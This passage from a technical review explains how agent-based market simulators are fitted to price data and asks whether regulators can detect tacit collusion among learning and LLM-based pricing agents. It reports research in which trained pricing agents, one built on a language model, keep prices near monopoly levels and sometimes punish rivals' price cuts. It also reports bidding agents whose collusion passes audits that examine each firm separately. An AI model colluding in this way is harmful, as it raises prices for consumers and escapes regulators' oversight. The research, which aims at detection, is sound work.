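# Inferring hidden trading and pricing strategies from market data with agent-based models, and whether this can detect tacit collusion among AI agents

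## The inference problem: observed prices and hidden strategies

An outside observer of a market can see prices, and perhaps the quantities traded, but not the rules participants use to decide what to bid or charge. Inferring hidden strategies means working backwards from the prices to those rules. Finance researchers try to do this by building simulated markets and adjusting the artificial traders until the simulated prices resemble real ones, often to learn what caused an event such as a flash crash (a sudden, short-lived collapse in prices). In competition economics, the hidden rules are sellers' pricing rules, and the concern is that together they keep prices high.

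Software now applies many of these rules. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set the prices of about a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. Firms are also beginning to hand pricing and trading to agents built on large language models (Tran and Yu, 2026, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*). Some of these programs learn by trying a price, recording the profit and adjusting, and nobody writes down the rule they arrive at. A regulator who suspects that two such programs have learned not to compete may have little evidence except their prices.

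### Orders, prices and simulated traders

Traders on an exchange trade through a limit order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, sorted by price and time of arrival. A limit order specifies a price and stays in the book if nobody accepts it. A market order trades at once at the best price available. In an example from *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the highest offer to buy is 100.00 and the lowest offer to sell is 100.50, so a market order to buy trades at 100.50. The mid-price is halfway between the two offers, at 100.25. Researchers mostly use the series of mid-prices as the record of the market, which discards much of the information in the book. For example, the mid-price is the same whether one share or ten thousand are on sale at 100.50.

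An agent-based model of such a market is a simulation in which many separately programmed traders send orders to a simulated exchange, and prices result from the matching of those orders. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibrating Financial Market Simulators with High-frequency Data*, work with a popular one, the model of Preis, Golke, Paul and Schneider. It has two types of trader: liquidity providers, who place limit orders, and liquidity takers, who send market orders. A strategy parameter is a number that sets how one type behaves. One such number here is the placement depth λ, which governs how far from the best available price a provider places an order. A provider who wants to buy looks up the lowest selling price a and bids

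bid = a − 1 − ⌊−λ ln u⌋,

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, the brackets mean rounding down, and prices are in ticks, the smallest step the exchange allows. If u comes out at 0.5, a provider with λ = 10 bids 7 ticks below the lowest selling price, and one with λ = 100 bids 70 ticks below it. A large λ therefore scatters orders over many prices and leaves few of them near the middle of the book, where a run of market orders can then move the price further. (In the full model λ varies over time. It starts from a base value λ₀ and rises when the market orders lean towards buying or selling, by an amount that a second parameter, C, controls.)

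Simulation runs from parameters to prices. Calibration is the inverse: given the prices, find the parameters. If M(w) stands for the price series that the simulator M produces under the parameters w, one would like the w for which M(w) equals the observed series. But M is a computer program, and in general no formula inverts it. Yang and colleagues therefore state the task, as most of the literature does, as a search for the w that minimises some measure D of the distance between the two series:

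w* = arg min D(observed series, M(w)).

In the example, the search would try many values of λ and keep the one whose simulated price movements come closest to the real ones.

Whether an estimate is meaningful depends on identification. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) call two parameter values observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability distribution for the data, and a model identifiable if it contains no two such values. If an outsider knows only the average number of limit orders that arrive in each step of the market, an average of 25 could come from 250 providers who each place an order with probability 0.1, or from 125 who do so with probability 0.2. The data determine only the product of the two numbers, and a longer record of the same kind would not separate them. Counting the providers would determine both.

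### Competitive and collusive prices

For sellers, the analysis depends on two benchmark prices. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) uses a market simple enough to compute both by hand. Two firms with no costs sell similar products. Firm 1 sells q₁ = A − Bp₁ + Cp₂ units, where p₁ is its own price and p₂ its rival's, and firm 2's demand mirrors this. Take A = 12, B = 2 and C = 1. Firm 1's best reply to p₂, the price that maximises its profit, is (A + Cp₂)/(2B), or 3 + p₂/4. The one-shot Nash price is the price at which neither firm would gain by changing its price alone if they competed only once. Here it is A/(2B − C) = 4. (The paper prints a formula twice as large, but its best replies give this one.) At this price, each firm sells 8 units and earns 32.

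A monopolist who owned both firms would charge the joint-profit price, A/(2(B − C)) = 6, and each firm would sell 6 units and earn 36. Two separate firms have trouble keeping that price, because if one charges 6, the other earns the most by charging 4.50, which brings it 40.50 and leaves the first with 27.

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) defines collusion as the use of strategies with a reward–punishment scheme, which removes the temptation to undercut. A firm that keeps to the high price can expect high prices from its rivals later, and a firm that undercuts can expect low ones. Suppose both firms charge 6 until one undercuts, and 4 forever afterwards. Undercutting then raises a firm's profit by 4.50 once and lowers it by 4 in every later period. If a firm values next period's profit at δ times this period's, keeping to 6 is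 worthwhile when 4δ/(1 − δ) is at least 4.50, which requires δ to be at least about 0.53, so a sufficiently patient firm will keep charging 6 without a contract.

A price above the one-shot Nash price is supracompetitive, whatever the cause. Harrington gives the example of firms that lobby for a legal price floor, where the price is high but nobody is colluding. Tacit collusion is narrower and means that firms keep the price high by responding to each other, without first agreeing to do so as they would in explicit collusion. Bichler and colleagues mention an explicit case, in which British poster sellers in a cartel used simple pricing algorithms to coordinate their prices on Amazon. Harrington describes a hypothetical tacit case, in which two booksellers each install a learning program, neither manager knows that the other has done so, and the programs learn collusive pricing rules. Competition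 law mostly prohibits the agreement, not the high price. Bichler and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" to mean supracompetitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce without being instructed to. This defines collusion by outcome, whereas Harrington defines it by strategy, and some of the field's disagreements come from that difference.

### Four levels of access

In the two-firm example, suppose an outsider sees each firm charge 6 and sell 6 units. If production costs nothing, 6 is the price that maximizes their joint profit. If each unit costs 3 to make, 6 is also the one-shot Nash price, (A + 3B)/(2B − C), so firms that are fully competing would produce the same prices and volumes. Even an outsider who knew the demand curve exactly could not tell the two cases apart without knowing the cost. How much the outsider can infer therefore depends on what they can observe, which can be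 divided into four levels.

Aggregate prices and volumes are the lowest level of data. Much of the work on calibrating market models uses only these, and a regulator can often collect them without asking for permission.

The next kind of data is orders tagged by trader, which an exchange could supply from its own records. Some strategy parameters then need very little inference. For example, an investigator can count the share of its orders that a trader cancels. In aggregate prices, that share shows up only through its effect on the book, mixed with the effects of other traders' orders. Tagged orders still show only what the trader did in the situations that arose.

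The third level adds cost and demand data to the prices, so the benchmarks can be computed. In laboratory work, the experimenters set cost and demand themselves. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) did this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, whose simulated market many later experiments reuse. In a replication, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, put the market's one-shot Nash price at about 1.473 and its monopoly price at about 1.925. They found that pairs of learning programs settled on average two-thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Bichler and colleagues note that researchers outside the laboratory typically lack the cost and demand knowledge needed for this comparison. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, try to overcome this problem by using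 data that the pricing algorithms themselves collect, which they test against a standard they call "plausible non-collusion".

At the fourth level, the authority can query the pricing policy itself. It switches off the program's learning, presents each market situation and records the price the program sets. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) studies this kind of access. In the two-firm game with fifteen possible prices, where each program looks only at last period's pair of prices, there are 15² = 225 situations, so 225 queries recover a program's entire rule. A price history shows the program's responses only in the situations that occurred. The number of situations grows quickly. With three firms and a memory of two periods, it is 15⁶, more than eleven million. The authority would also have to check that the firm actually uses the policy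 it queried. Source code and training data would provide more information, but Eschenbaum and Meylahn expect them to be hard to obtain and interpret.

Access at one of these levels does not guarantee access at the levels below it. For example, an authority that can query a policy but has no cost data learns how the program would react to a price cut, but may still be unable to tell whether the program's usual price is high.

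### Three claims that are easily confused

A researcher who fits a model to market data may want to claim that the model reproduces the data, that its parameters are the true ones, or that the behaviour they describe is collusive. Establishing the first claim supports the other two much less than is often assumed.

A model can fit prices well without recovering the true parameters, as Platt and Gebbie (2016) found in *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?*. They fitted six parameters of the Preis model to a week of one-minute prices for Anglo American, a mining company listed in Johannesburg, and repeated the search 20 times from random starting points. The runs fitted the prices about equally well but ended with different parameters. Repeated searches did agree when they refitted only λ₀ and C, the two parameters that set order prices, and held the other four fixed. C came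 out close to 19 each time, although the best of the original 20 fits had put it at 33. The other four, which include how often traders submit and cancel orders, stayed undetermined even when fitted without λ₀ and C. Platt and Gebbie say the search method could be at fault but think it more likely that the order-matching process hides the effect of these four parameters on the price.

The best fit reproduced the data only partly. It came close on the mean and standard deviation of the log price, but its kurtosis, a measure of the weight of extreme values, was between 2.4 and 3.4, compared with 1.24 in the real series. Whether a model counts as reproducing the data therefore depends on which features the researcher chooses to judge it by.

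In a companion paper, *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading* (2016), Platt and Gebbie ask how a researcher without a unique set of parameters can argue that a change in the model reflects the same change in the market. If the data are compatible with either many or few high-frequency traders, researchers can learn little about the effect of limiting such traders by simulating fewer of them. Platt and Gebbie also point out that models of very different design reproduce the familiar statistical features of returns equally well. A researcher could therefore find a unique best set of parameters for a model that describes the wrong process, and a close fit would not rule out this misspecification.

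Collusion raises a separate difficulty, because it concerns what a firm would do if its rival cut its price, and while prices stay high nobody may ever cut. Tran and Yu built a case that isolates the point. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices, in one version against a rival that copied its last price and in another against a rival that kept undercutting it. Each trained agent then played against a copy of itself. In the runs they tabulate, both pairs earned 96 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly profit. The researchers then forced one agent in each pair to cut its price by 10 per cent for a single period. The agent that had trained against the copier did not react at all. The agent that had trained against the undercutter matched the cut in full. Only the latter pair was enforcing its high price, and nothing in the profits gave this away. (Enforcement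 of this kind appeared in four of nine training runs, so it is no general property of such agents.)

High prices can also arise without any possibility of punishment. The firms in Cho and Williams's model care only about current profit. Each keeps estimating how its rival's price moves with its own, and occasionally random shocks coincide in a way that leads both to believe the other will follow a price increase. Both then raise their prices, which seems to confirm the belief, and prices climb close to the level that would maximize their joint profit before drifting back. On a chart, this would look like a cartel followed by a price war. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that firms using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, can lock in a high price simply because they never tried undercutting while they were still experimenting, and so never learned that it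 was profitable.

Even when researchers know the strategies completely, they may disagree about whether to call them collusive. Calvano and colleagues concluded that their Q-learning programs punish defection. Tran and Yu agree, because in their tests the rival answered a one-period price cut with a larger cut, which made the first cut unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found that a one-period cut is unprofitable in 92 per cent of their pairs. They then computed the best possible deviation against each frozen policy, which can last longer than one period, and found that it raises profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The studies therefore agree about the one-period cut but disagree about whether a scheme that deters it, but not the best deviation, counts as punishment. For an economist who defines collusion by incentives, the profitability of the best deviation is the more damaging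 result for the claim of collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) questions the standard view that collusion requires threats at all.

Collusive behavior can also look competitive. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes bidding agents that different firms have built on the same underlying model. Each agent's bids have exactly the same distribution as a competitive bidder's, and only the dependence between the agents' bids differs. For example, if two bidders each bid low half of the time, both bid low in a quarter of the auctions when they choose independently, but in half of them when their choices always coincide. An investigator who compares each firm's bids with a competitive benchmark, one firm at a time, would find nothing wrong.

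## Choosing the market model and its candidate strategies

Calibration can find only strategies that the chosen model can represent, so the result depends heavily on which model is chosen before fitting. Four models recur in the literature, and they differ mainly in what their traders respond to.

Their parameters are either mechanical or behavioural. Mechanical parameters describe the flow of orders, such as how often they arrive, how far they are from the best price and how soon traders cancel them. Behavioural parameters describe what a trader responds to and how strongly, such as how much it buys after the price has risen. An exchange's order messages record the flow of orders but not the reasons for them, so researchers can often measure mechanical parameters but usually have to infer behavioural ones.

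### Zero-intelligence traders

In the simplest model, traders act at random. *Deep Calibration of Market Simulations using Neural Density Estimators and Embedding Networks* (Stillman, Baggott and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which each trader sends a limit order with probability α and a market order with probability μ in every time step, and each waiting order disappears with probability δ. All orders are for one unit. A limit order to buy is priced at m − D and a limit order to sell at m + D, where m is the mid-price and D is a random distance drawn from an exponential distribution, so short distances are common and long ones are rare.

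The model's four parameters (α, μ, δ and the average of D) are all mechanical. If 100 traders together send 30 limit orders and 10 market orders per step, α is 0.3 and μ is 0.1. If 2 per cent of the waiting orders are cancelled in each step (δ = 0.02), the book grows until cancellations balance the net inflow, at (30 − 10)/0.02 = 1,000 orders. Anyone with the order messages can measure these quantities without running a simulation.

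Random traders reproduce a surprising amount. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, recounts a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder, whose simulated traders bid at random but could not make loss-making trades. They realised almost as much of the possible gains from trade as human traders did, whereas random traders without that constraint did not. Aldridge concludes that the rules of a market do most of the work. For someone trying to infer strategies this is discouraging, because an outcome that random and human traders both produce says little about which of them was trading. (Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, and price movements may reveal more.)

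### The Preis model of liquidity providers and takers

Platt and Gebbie simulate the Preis model, which has a little more structure, with 250 liquidity providers and 250 liquidity takers. In each step, each provider sends a limit order with probability α. The order is equally likely to be a buy or a sell, and the placement rule given earlier sets its price. Each taker then sends a market order with probability μ, which is a buy with probability q. Each waiting order disappears with probability δ. The probability q starts at ½ and moves by a fixed amount ΔS in every step, towards ½ with probability ½ + |q − ½| and otherwise away from it.

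The full formula for the placement depth λ, which rises when the takers lean to one side, is

λ(t) = λ₀ (1 + C · |q(t) − ½| / s),

where s is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of q from ½, which the researchers compute in a separate run of 100,000 steps. When q is at its typical distance from ½, λ equals λ₀(1 + C). With the model's original settings, λ₀ = 100 and C = 10, that is a rise from 100 to 1,100. A provider whose random number u is 0.5 then bids 763 ticks below the lowest selling price instead of 70.

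The six free parameters are α, μ, δ, λ₀, ΔS and C. Only C describes a response, the providers' retreat when takers lean towards buying or selling. ΔS describes how quickly that leaning drifts, which is not a reaction to anything. ΔS still matters for realism, because buy orders in real markets tend to follow buy orders for long stretches. Platt and Gebbie found no such persistence with the original ΔS of 0.001. It appeared with their fitted value of 0.0328 and disappeared when they lowered ΔS.

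No setting of the six parameters makes a taker buy because the price has risen or because the share looks cheap. A search over these parameters therefore cannot find trend followers, even in a market full of them, and would probably adjust ΔS to account for the persistence that trend followers cause.

The ranges allowed for each parameter exclude further candidates. In *Calibrating Agent-Based Financial Markets Simulators with Pretrainable Automatic Posterior Transformation-Based Surrogates*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let α, ΔS and δ vary between 0.05 and 0.10 and μ between 0.10 and 0.50. The original settings of all four (0.15, 0.001, 0.025 and 0.025) lie outside those ranges. With these ranges, takers also send at least as many orders as providers, which would drain the book in Platt and Gebbie's version. (The ranges for α and μ may have been swapped in print.) The ranges do no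 harm in Jiang and colleagues' own tests, which use data generated from parameters inside them, but with real data the true values could lie outside. Their version also has 125 traders of each type, so the same α means half as many orders. Estimates from two papers that both calibrate "the Preis model" are therefore not directly comparable.

Platt and Gebbie divide the parameters differently. They class arrival and cancellation rates as behaviour, since traders decide when to submit and cancel, and order prices as part of the market's structure. Their classification is reasonable, but it doesn't separate parameters that can be measured directly from those that must be inferred, since both submission rates and order prices can be measured from order messages.

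### The extended Chiarella model

Traders in the extended Chiarella model do have reasons to buy and sell. Majewski, Ciliberti and Bouchaud (2018), in *Co-existence of Trend and Value in Financial Markets*, built it from a 1992 model by the economist Carl Chiarella. It has no order book. Three groups of traders each generate a demand, which is negative when they sell:

- fundamentalists: κ′(V − P)
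- trend followers: β′ tanh(γM)
- noise traders: σ′ε

P is the logarithm of the price, V is the logarithm of what fundamentalists think the asset is worth, and ε is a random number with mean zero. M is the trend, a running average of past price changes updated by M(new) = (1 − η)M(old) + η × (latest change). Because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off at 1, the trend followers' demand grows with the trend at first but never exceeds β′.

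The price then moves in proportion to total demand. If φ is the price impact, meaning the price change that one unit of excess buying causes, then

P(t+1) − P(t) = κ(V − P) + β tanh(γM) + σε,

with κ = φκ′, β = φβ′ and σ = φσ′. The coefficients one can fit to prices thus mix behaviour with mechanics. Forceful fundamentalists in a market that absorbs large orders easily and timid ones in a thin market can have the same κ, and only data on orders or volumes could separate them.

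The relative strength of the groups determines how the price behaves. Without random shocks, the price settles at V if β is small, but cycles around V forever if β exceeds (η + κ)/(ηγ). With κ = 0.08, γ = 50 and η = 1/7, the threshold is about 0.031.

Majewski and colleagues fixed η and γ in advance and estimated the remaining parameters from monthly prices, some going back to 1800. They set η to 1/7 because the returns of trend-following funds suggest a horizon of about six months. They fixed γ because the data can hardly separate it from β. For weak trends, tanh(γM) is close to γM, so only the product βγ affects the price. V is not observable, so they estimated its path from the prices too, which makes the fundamentalists' beliefs about value partly a product of the model. For the US stock index, their V is higher than a standard estimate based on dividends, and the gap widens after the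 1950s. By the dividend measure, US shares have been overpriced since the 1970s, while in their model the price oscillates around V.

The noise traders represent everyone outside the other two groups. The estimated σ was well above the volatility of V for every asset, so much of the price movement in the model comes from traders whose strategy is not modeled.

### ABIDES

*ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) presents a platform rather than a single model. It simulates an exchange with nanosecond resolution, messages modelled on NASDAQ's, and a separate transmission delay between each pair of participants. Researchers add their own traders, so the candidate strategies vary between studies.

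*Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a typical population of agents. 100 noise agents place orders of fixed size in a random direction. Ten value agents compare the mid-price with a forecast based on a fundamental value, which they observe from outside the market. In ABIDES, this value usually follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, as *Neural Stochastic Agent-Based Limit Order Book Simulation* (2023) describes, so it moves randomly but tends to return to a long-run level. Ten momentum agents trade when the average price of the last 20 steps crosses that of the last 50. Another agent supplies liquidity by placing orders at fixed intervals. Market makers, who offer to buy and sell at the same time, compete to trade with 50 investors.

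Researchers calibrate ABIDES by searching over configurations of agents, and the number of momentum agents has the same role as β in the Chiarella model. Byrd and colleagues point out that historical data do not record transmission delays, which are mechanical, so not every mechanical parameter can be measured.

| Parameter | Model | Kind | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of limit orders, market orders and cancellations (α, μ, δ) | Zero-intelligence, Preis | Mechanical | Count in order data |
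| Usual order depth (average D, λ₀) | Zero-intelligence, Preis | Mechanical | Measure in order data |
| Drift in takers' leaning (ΔS) | Preis | Mechanical | Estimate from the sequence of buys and sells |
| Providers' retreat from one-sided trading (C) | Preis | Behavioural | Estimate by comparing order depth with the balance of buys and sells |
| Price impact (φ) | Chiarella | Mechanical | Compare price changes with net buying |
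| Strength of value trading and trend following (κ, β) | Chiarella | Behavioural | Infer |
| Saturation and memory of trend followers (γ, η) | Chiarella | Behavioural | Infer, or fix in advance |
| Size of noise demand (σ) | Chiarella | Remainder | Infer |
| Transmission delays | ABIDES | Mechanical | Seldom in historical data |
| Number of agents of each type, and their rules | ABIDES | Behavioural | Infer |

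### Measuring some parameters and inferring the rest

A model can combine a realistic order book with traders who have reasons to trade. *Agent-based Liquidity Risk Modelling for Financial Markets* (Vytelingum, Baggott and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to estimate the cost of selling a large position quickly. The researchers calibrated it to one day of trading in Hang Seng Index futures, 23 December 2022, for which they had 3.4 million order messages and 85,000 trades.

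They took the mechanical part from these data. They measured the arrival rates of limit and market orders separately for each minute of the day. Whenever a simulated trader places a limit order, the program copies the depth, size and lifetime of a real one, drawn at random from those placed at a similar time of day and with a similar gap between the best buying and selling prices. They estimated price impact by regression and found that net buying of Q contracts within a second moves the price by about 0.561√Q, or 5.6 points for 100 contracts.

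Chiarella traders decide whether to buy or sell. They include fundamentalists, noise traders, and two groups of trend followers, one that reacts to the latest price changes and another that follows slow trends. Six of their parameters were hidden because, as the researchers wrote, "we do not know the trading behaviour behind each order". The researchers searched for the values that made the simulated market best match a list of statistics of the real one. They obtained κ = 0.011 for the fundamentalists, β = 1.976 and γ = 5.26 for the slow trend followers, β = 0.530 and γ = 290,000 for the fast trend followers, and σ = 0.249 for the noise traders.

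Estimates such as the γ of 290,000 need careful interpretation, because doubling the value would barely change the modelled behaviour. With so large a γ, even the smallest price change pushes tanh to its limit, so the fast trend followers react to the direction of a move and hardly at all to its size.

Measuring some parameters and inferring only the rest can also hide strategies. Real traders chose the depth, size and lifetime of the orders that the program copies, perhaps strategically. If dealers tacitly agreed to quote far from the mid-price, their wide quotes would enter this model as a measured property of the order flow, and none of the six behavioural parameters would reflect them. That does not matter for estimating the cost of a sale, but it would matter a great deal to a regulator looking for collusion.

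### Small and large models

A small model is easier to fit but leaves out more strategies. *Understanding Intra-day Price Formation Process by Agent-based Financial Market Simulation* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues) reduces the Chiarella model to three traders, one of each type, and three fitted parameters, κ, β and σ. It reports realistic minute-by-minute prices for 75 stocks on exchanges in New York, London and Hong Kong. However, it obtains V by smoothing the observed prices. The fundamentalists therefore push the simulated price towards a smoothed copy of the prices the model is supposed to reproduce, which makes a good match easier to achieve and less informative about real traders.

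Leaving something out of a model sometimes makes it fit poorly. Majewski and colleagues found that prices far from V return faster than their first model allowed, so they added a term κ₃(V − P)³ to the fundamentalists' demand, which makes them trade disproportionately more when the mispricing is large. *Revisiting the Excess Volatility Puzzle Through the Lens of the Chiarella Model* (2025) likewise finds that only a non-linear version is consistent with many of the known regularities, including a distribution of mispricing with two peaks, one for overvalued and one for undervalued markets. But a model can also fit well despite an omission. None of the four models, as researchers usually set them up, includes a trader who watches a particular rival and responds to its moves. If researchers calibrated these models to a market run by a cartel, they would get some mixture of value trading, trend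 following and noise, and the fit might be good.

Each strategy added to the model brings more parameters. In *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022), liquidity providers place their orders closer to the best price when their own side of the book is crowded, and further away when the other side is. One parameter sets how strongly crowding affects where they place their orders, and a second sets how strongly it affects the size of those orders. Bai, Balch and colleagues point out in *Calibrating Over-Parametrized Simulation Models* (2021) that a model rich enough to contain the true process may no longer be identifiable. This problem resembles overfitting in machine learning, but the usual check, testing the model on data held back from the fitting, is not enough here because researchers want to simulate conditions that nobody has observed yet, such as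 a new trading rule.

Researchers have found ways to ease the trade-off. *Simulation and estimation of an agent-based market-model with a matching engine* (Jericevich, Chang and Gebbie, 2021) keeps the traders' rules few and simple but models the exchange realistically, with orders arriving at irregular moments and traders reacting to events instead of taking turns. Majewski and colleagues estimate one κ and one β for all stock indices together, which gives them more observations per parameter but assumes that trend followers are equally strong in America and Japan. Measuring parameters directly, as in the Hang Seng model, requires fewer assumptions than either approach, but is possible only where the order data exist. Having fewer parameters left to estimate does not guarantee that they can be recovered.

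### Simulated traders that learn

Some recent simulators include traders trained by reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* places one such trader among rule-based ones, and *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* trains market makers in ABIDES. In both, the rest of the market still follows fixed rules, so the models still have the parameters described above.

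The learning trader has no β to set or estimate, because any tendency to follow trends results from training. Instead, the researcher chooses what the trader observes, what it is rewarded for, how quickly it learns and how much it experiments. Calibrating these settings would require retraining the trader for every candidate value, and the same settings can lead to different strategies in different runs. Traders built on language models would be even harder to calibrate. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiments, where language models act as sellers, a seller's behaviour depends on the underlying model, its instructions and its training. A search cannot move through alternative instructions in small steps, as it can through values of λ₀.

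## Fitting the model by simulation and search

After choosing a model, researchers fit it by trial and error. A program proposes parameter values, runs the simulator several times with them and computes how far the simulated data are from the observed data. It then uses the result to propose new values and repeats the process until the distance stops falling or computing time runs out. The outcome depends on how the researchers measure distance and how the program picks new values.

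Most researchers compare the simulated and observed returns using summary statistics, which depend much less on the particular random events in each series than the individual returns do. They do this because the most obvious distance, the average squared difference between the simulated and observed return in each period, does not work for a simulator with random traders. Suppose both series average zero, the observed returns have a variance of 1, and the simulated returns have a variance of v. Because the two series result from different random events, their average squared difference is about 1 + v, however good the model is. This is smallest when v = 0, so the search would end with a market in which the price never moves.

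### The method of simulated moments

In the method of simulated moments, researchers choose a list of summary statistics (moments) and compute them for the observed series, which gives m_obs. They average the same statistics over the simulated runs, which gives m_sim, and search for the parameters that minimise

J = (m_sim − m_obs)′ W (m_sim − m_obs).

W is a square table of weights, and the prime turns a column of numbers into a row so the multiplication gives a single number. If W's off-diagonal weights are zero, J is the sum of the squared gaps, each multiplied by its weight. Habtemariam and Lee (2026), in *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models*, use seven statistics. Three are the variance of returns, their kurtosis and the correlation between one return and the next. The other four measure how strongly large price movements cluster, by correlating absolute returns,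 and separately squared returns, with their own values one and five periods later.

The two-parameter model r(t+1) = βr(t) + noise is simple enough to fit by hand. Here r(t) is the return in period t, and the noise has variance σ². A positive β means that price rises tend to follow rises, as they might in a market with many trend followers. The autocorrelation (the correlation between successive returns) equals β, and the variance of returns equals σ²/(1 − β²), so no simulator is needed. If the observed autocorrelation is 0.2 and the observed variance is 1.0, then β = 0.2 and σ² = 1.0 × (1 − 0.04) = 0.96.

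A search would have to find these values by trying others. At β = 0.1 and σ² = 1, the model's autocorrelation is 0.1 and its variance is 1/(1 − 0.01), or about 1.0101. With equal weights,

J = (0.1 − 0.2)² + (1.0101 − 1.0)² ≈ 0.0101,

while at β = 0.2 and σ² = 0.96 it is zero. The result depends on which statistics the researcher includes. If she matched only the variance, β = 0 and σ² = 1 would fit perfectly too, and she would miss the trend following.

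With equal weights, the result depends on the units. The variance of 1.0 is for returns in per cent. If the same returns were written as fractions, the variance would be 0.0001, and a simulated market with twice that variance would add only a hundred-millionth to J. The search would then match the autocorrelation, and the variance would have almost no effect on the fit.

Researchers usually set W to the inverse of the covariance matrix of the observed statistics, which gives more weight to statistics that the data determine precisely. With 1,000 observed returns, the standard error in the example is about 0.03 for the autocorrelation and 0.05 for the variance. If one candidate misses the autocorrelation by 0.1 and another misses the variance by 0.1, equal weights give a J of 0.01 for both. Dividing each squared gap by its squared standard error instead gives a J of about 10.4 for the first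 and 4.6 for the second. The off-diagonal entries of W correct for overlap between statistics. For instance, the correlations of absolute and of squared returns both measure the clustering of large movements, which would count almost twice without the correction.

To estimate W, researchers need to know how much the statistics would vary if history ran again. Jericevich, McKechnie and Gebbie (2021), in *Calibrating an adaptive Farmer-Joshi agent-based model for financial markets*, approximate this with a moving block bootstrap. They build artificial histories from randomly drawn 100-day blocks of the real one, compute the statistics for each, and measure how the statistics vary together. Drawing single days would destroy the clustering that several of the statistics describe.

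Each candidate needs several runs because the simulated statistics are also uncertain. In the example, one simulated series of 1,000 returns at the correct parameters would give an average J of about 0.003 by chance (with equal weights). The incorrect parameters β = 0.18 and σ² = 0.96 give a J of only 0.0005 when the model's statistics are exact. With one run per candidate, an incorrect candidate therefore often has the lowest J. Habtemariam and Lee average the statistics over 20 runs, which reduces the part of J due to chance to about 0.00016. They also reuse the same 20 sets of random numbers for every candidate, so that differences in J come mostly from the parameters.

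More simulation runs do not reduce the uncertainty in the observed statistics, because the market has only one history. With 1,000 returns, an observed autocorrelation of 0.2 is compatible with any β between about 0.14 and 0.26.

### Moving a simplex and breeding candidates

A program can try all 400 combinations of two parameters with 20 values each, but with six parameters there are 64 million combinations. Each trial can also be slow. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, fitting five minutes of second-by-second prices takes more than 240 minutes, because the simulator takes about 15 seconds per run and needs thousands of runs. *EvoMarket* (2026) estimates that one method, which computes a posterior distribution, can take about 155 hours on a 40-core machine for one asset and one trading day. Search methods try to find good parameter values with fewer trials.

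The Nelder–Mead method keeps one more candidate than there are parameters, so with two parameters the candidates form a triangle. Each step replaces the worst corner, usually by reflecting it through the midpoint of the others. Suppose the corners in the example, written as (β, σ²), are (0, 1), (0.1, 1) and (0.1, 0.9). With equal weights, their J values are 0.040, 0.010 and 0.018. The midpoint of the two better corners is (0.1, 0.95), and reflecting the worst corner through it gives (0.2, 0.9), where J is 0.004, lower than at any of the original three. The triangle can still shrink into a local minimum, where J is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest overall. Threshold accepting reduces this risk by occasionally shifting the whole triangle and keeping the shift even if J rises, as long as the rise stays below a set limit.

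A genetic algorithm selects candidates with low J from a population, mixes their parameter values to produce new candidates, changes some values at random and repeats. Habtemariam and Lee use 50 candidates and 50 generations, which makes 2,500 evaluations, or 50,000 simulations at 20 runs each. They also test particle swarm optimisation, which takes the same amount of computation. In this method, each of 50 candidates moves through the parameter space, drawn towards the best point it has visited and the best point any candidate has visited.

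Jericevich and colleagues compared a genetic algorithm with Nelder–Mead and threshold accepting on a model by Farmer and Joshi. In this model, trend followers and value investors open a position only when the price is far enough from a reference level, and close it when the gap narrows past a second threshold. The reference level is a past price for trend followers and an estimate of value for value investors. They fitted the model's 14 parameters to about eleven years of daily closing prices of Anglo American, the mining company in Platt and Gebbie's experiments, using nine statistics. They also fitted an adaptive version with 16 parameters, in which traders tend to switch to whichever of the two strategies would have earned more over the last H days.

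Neither search could make the standard model produce enough extreme returns. The excess kurtosis of the real returns was 4.04, but the best fits reached only 0.26 with the genetic algorithm and 1.07 with Nelder–Mead. In the adaptive model, the same searches reached 6.79 and 2.68. Jericevich and colleagues reasonably attribute the shortfall to the standard model, since only the model differed. Running two unrelated searches helps because a failure they share is less likely to be an accident of one algorithm.

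Repeated searches produced very similar fits with widely varying parameters. With Nelder–Mead, the 95 per cent interval for the number of traders of each type in the standard model ran from 48 to 203. In the adaptive model, the market's liquidity parameter was 3.27 in the best Nelder–Mead run, outside that method's interval of 5.47 to 12.09. Jericevich and colleagues describe many local minima and a surface that is flat or haphazard in many directions. Nine statistics also cannot in general determine 14 parameters, let alone 16, whatever the search method.

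They nevertheless draw one conclusion about behaviour, that traders judge a strategy by its profits over roughly 40 to 60 trading days. The genetic algorithm's interval for this period, H, is 43 to 57 days, which supports the conclusion, but Nelder–Mead's is much wider, at 26 to 72 days. The estimate also assumes that traders switch strategies in the way the model describes, which neither search tests.

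Nelder–Mead's best run had the lower J in both versions of the model (16.1 against 20.6 in the adaptive one), but the researchers judged that the genetic algorithm better reproduced the familiar features of returns, including fat tails. The weights are a likely reason. W is based on how precisely the data determine each statistic, not on how informative the statistic is about the traders. Kurtosis depends on a few extreme days, so it has a large standard error and gets little weight, and a search can miss it while raising J only slightly.

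### Predicting the distance before simulating

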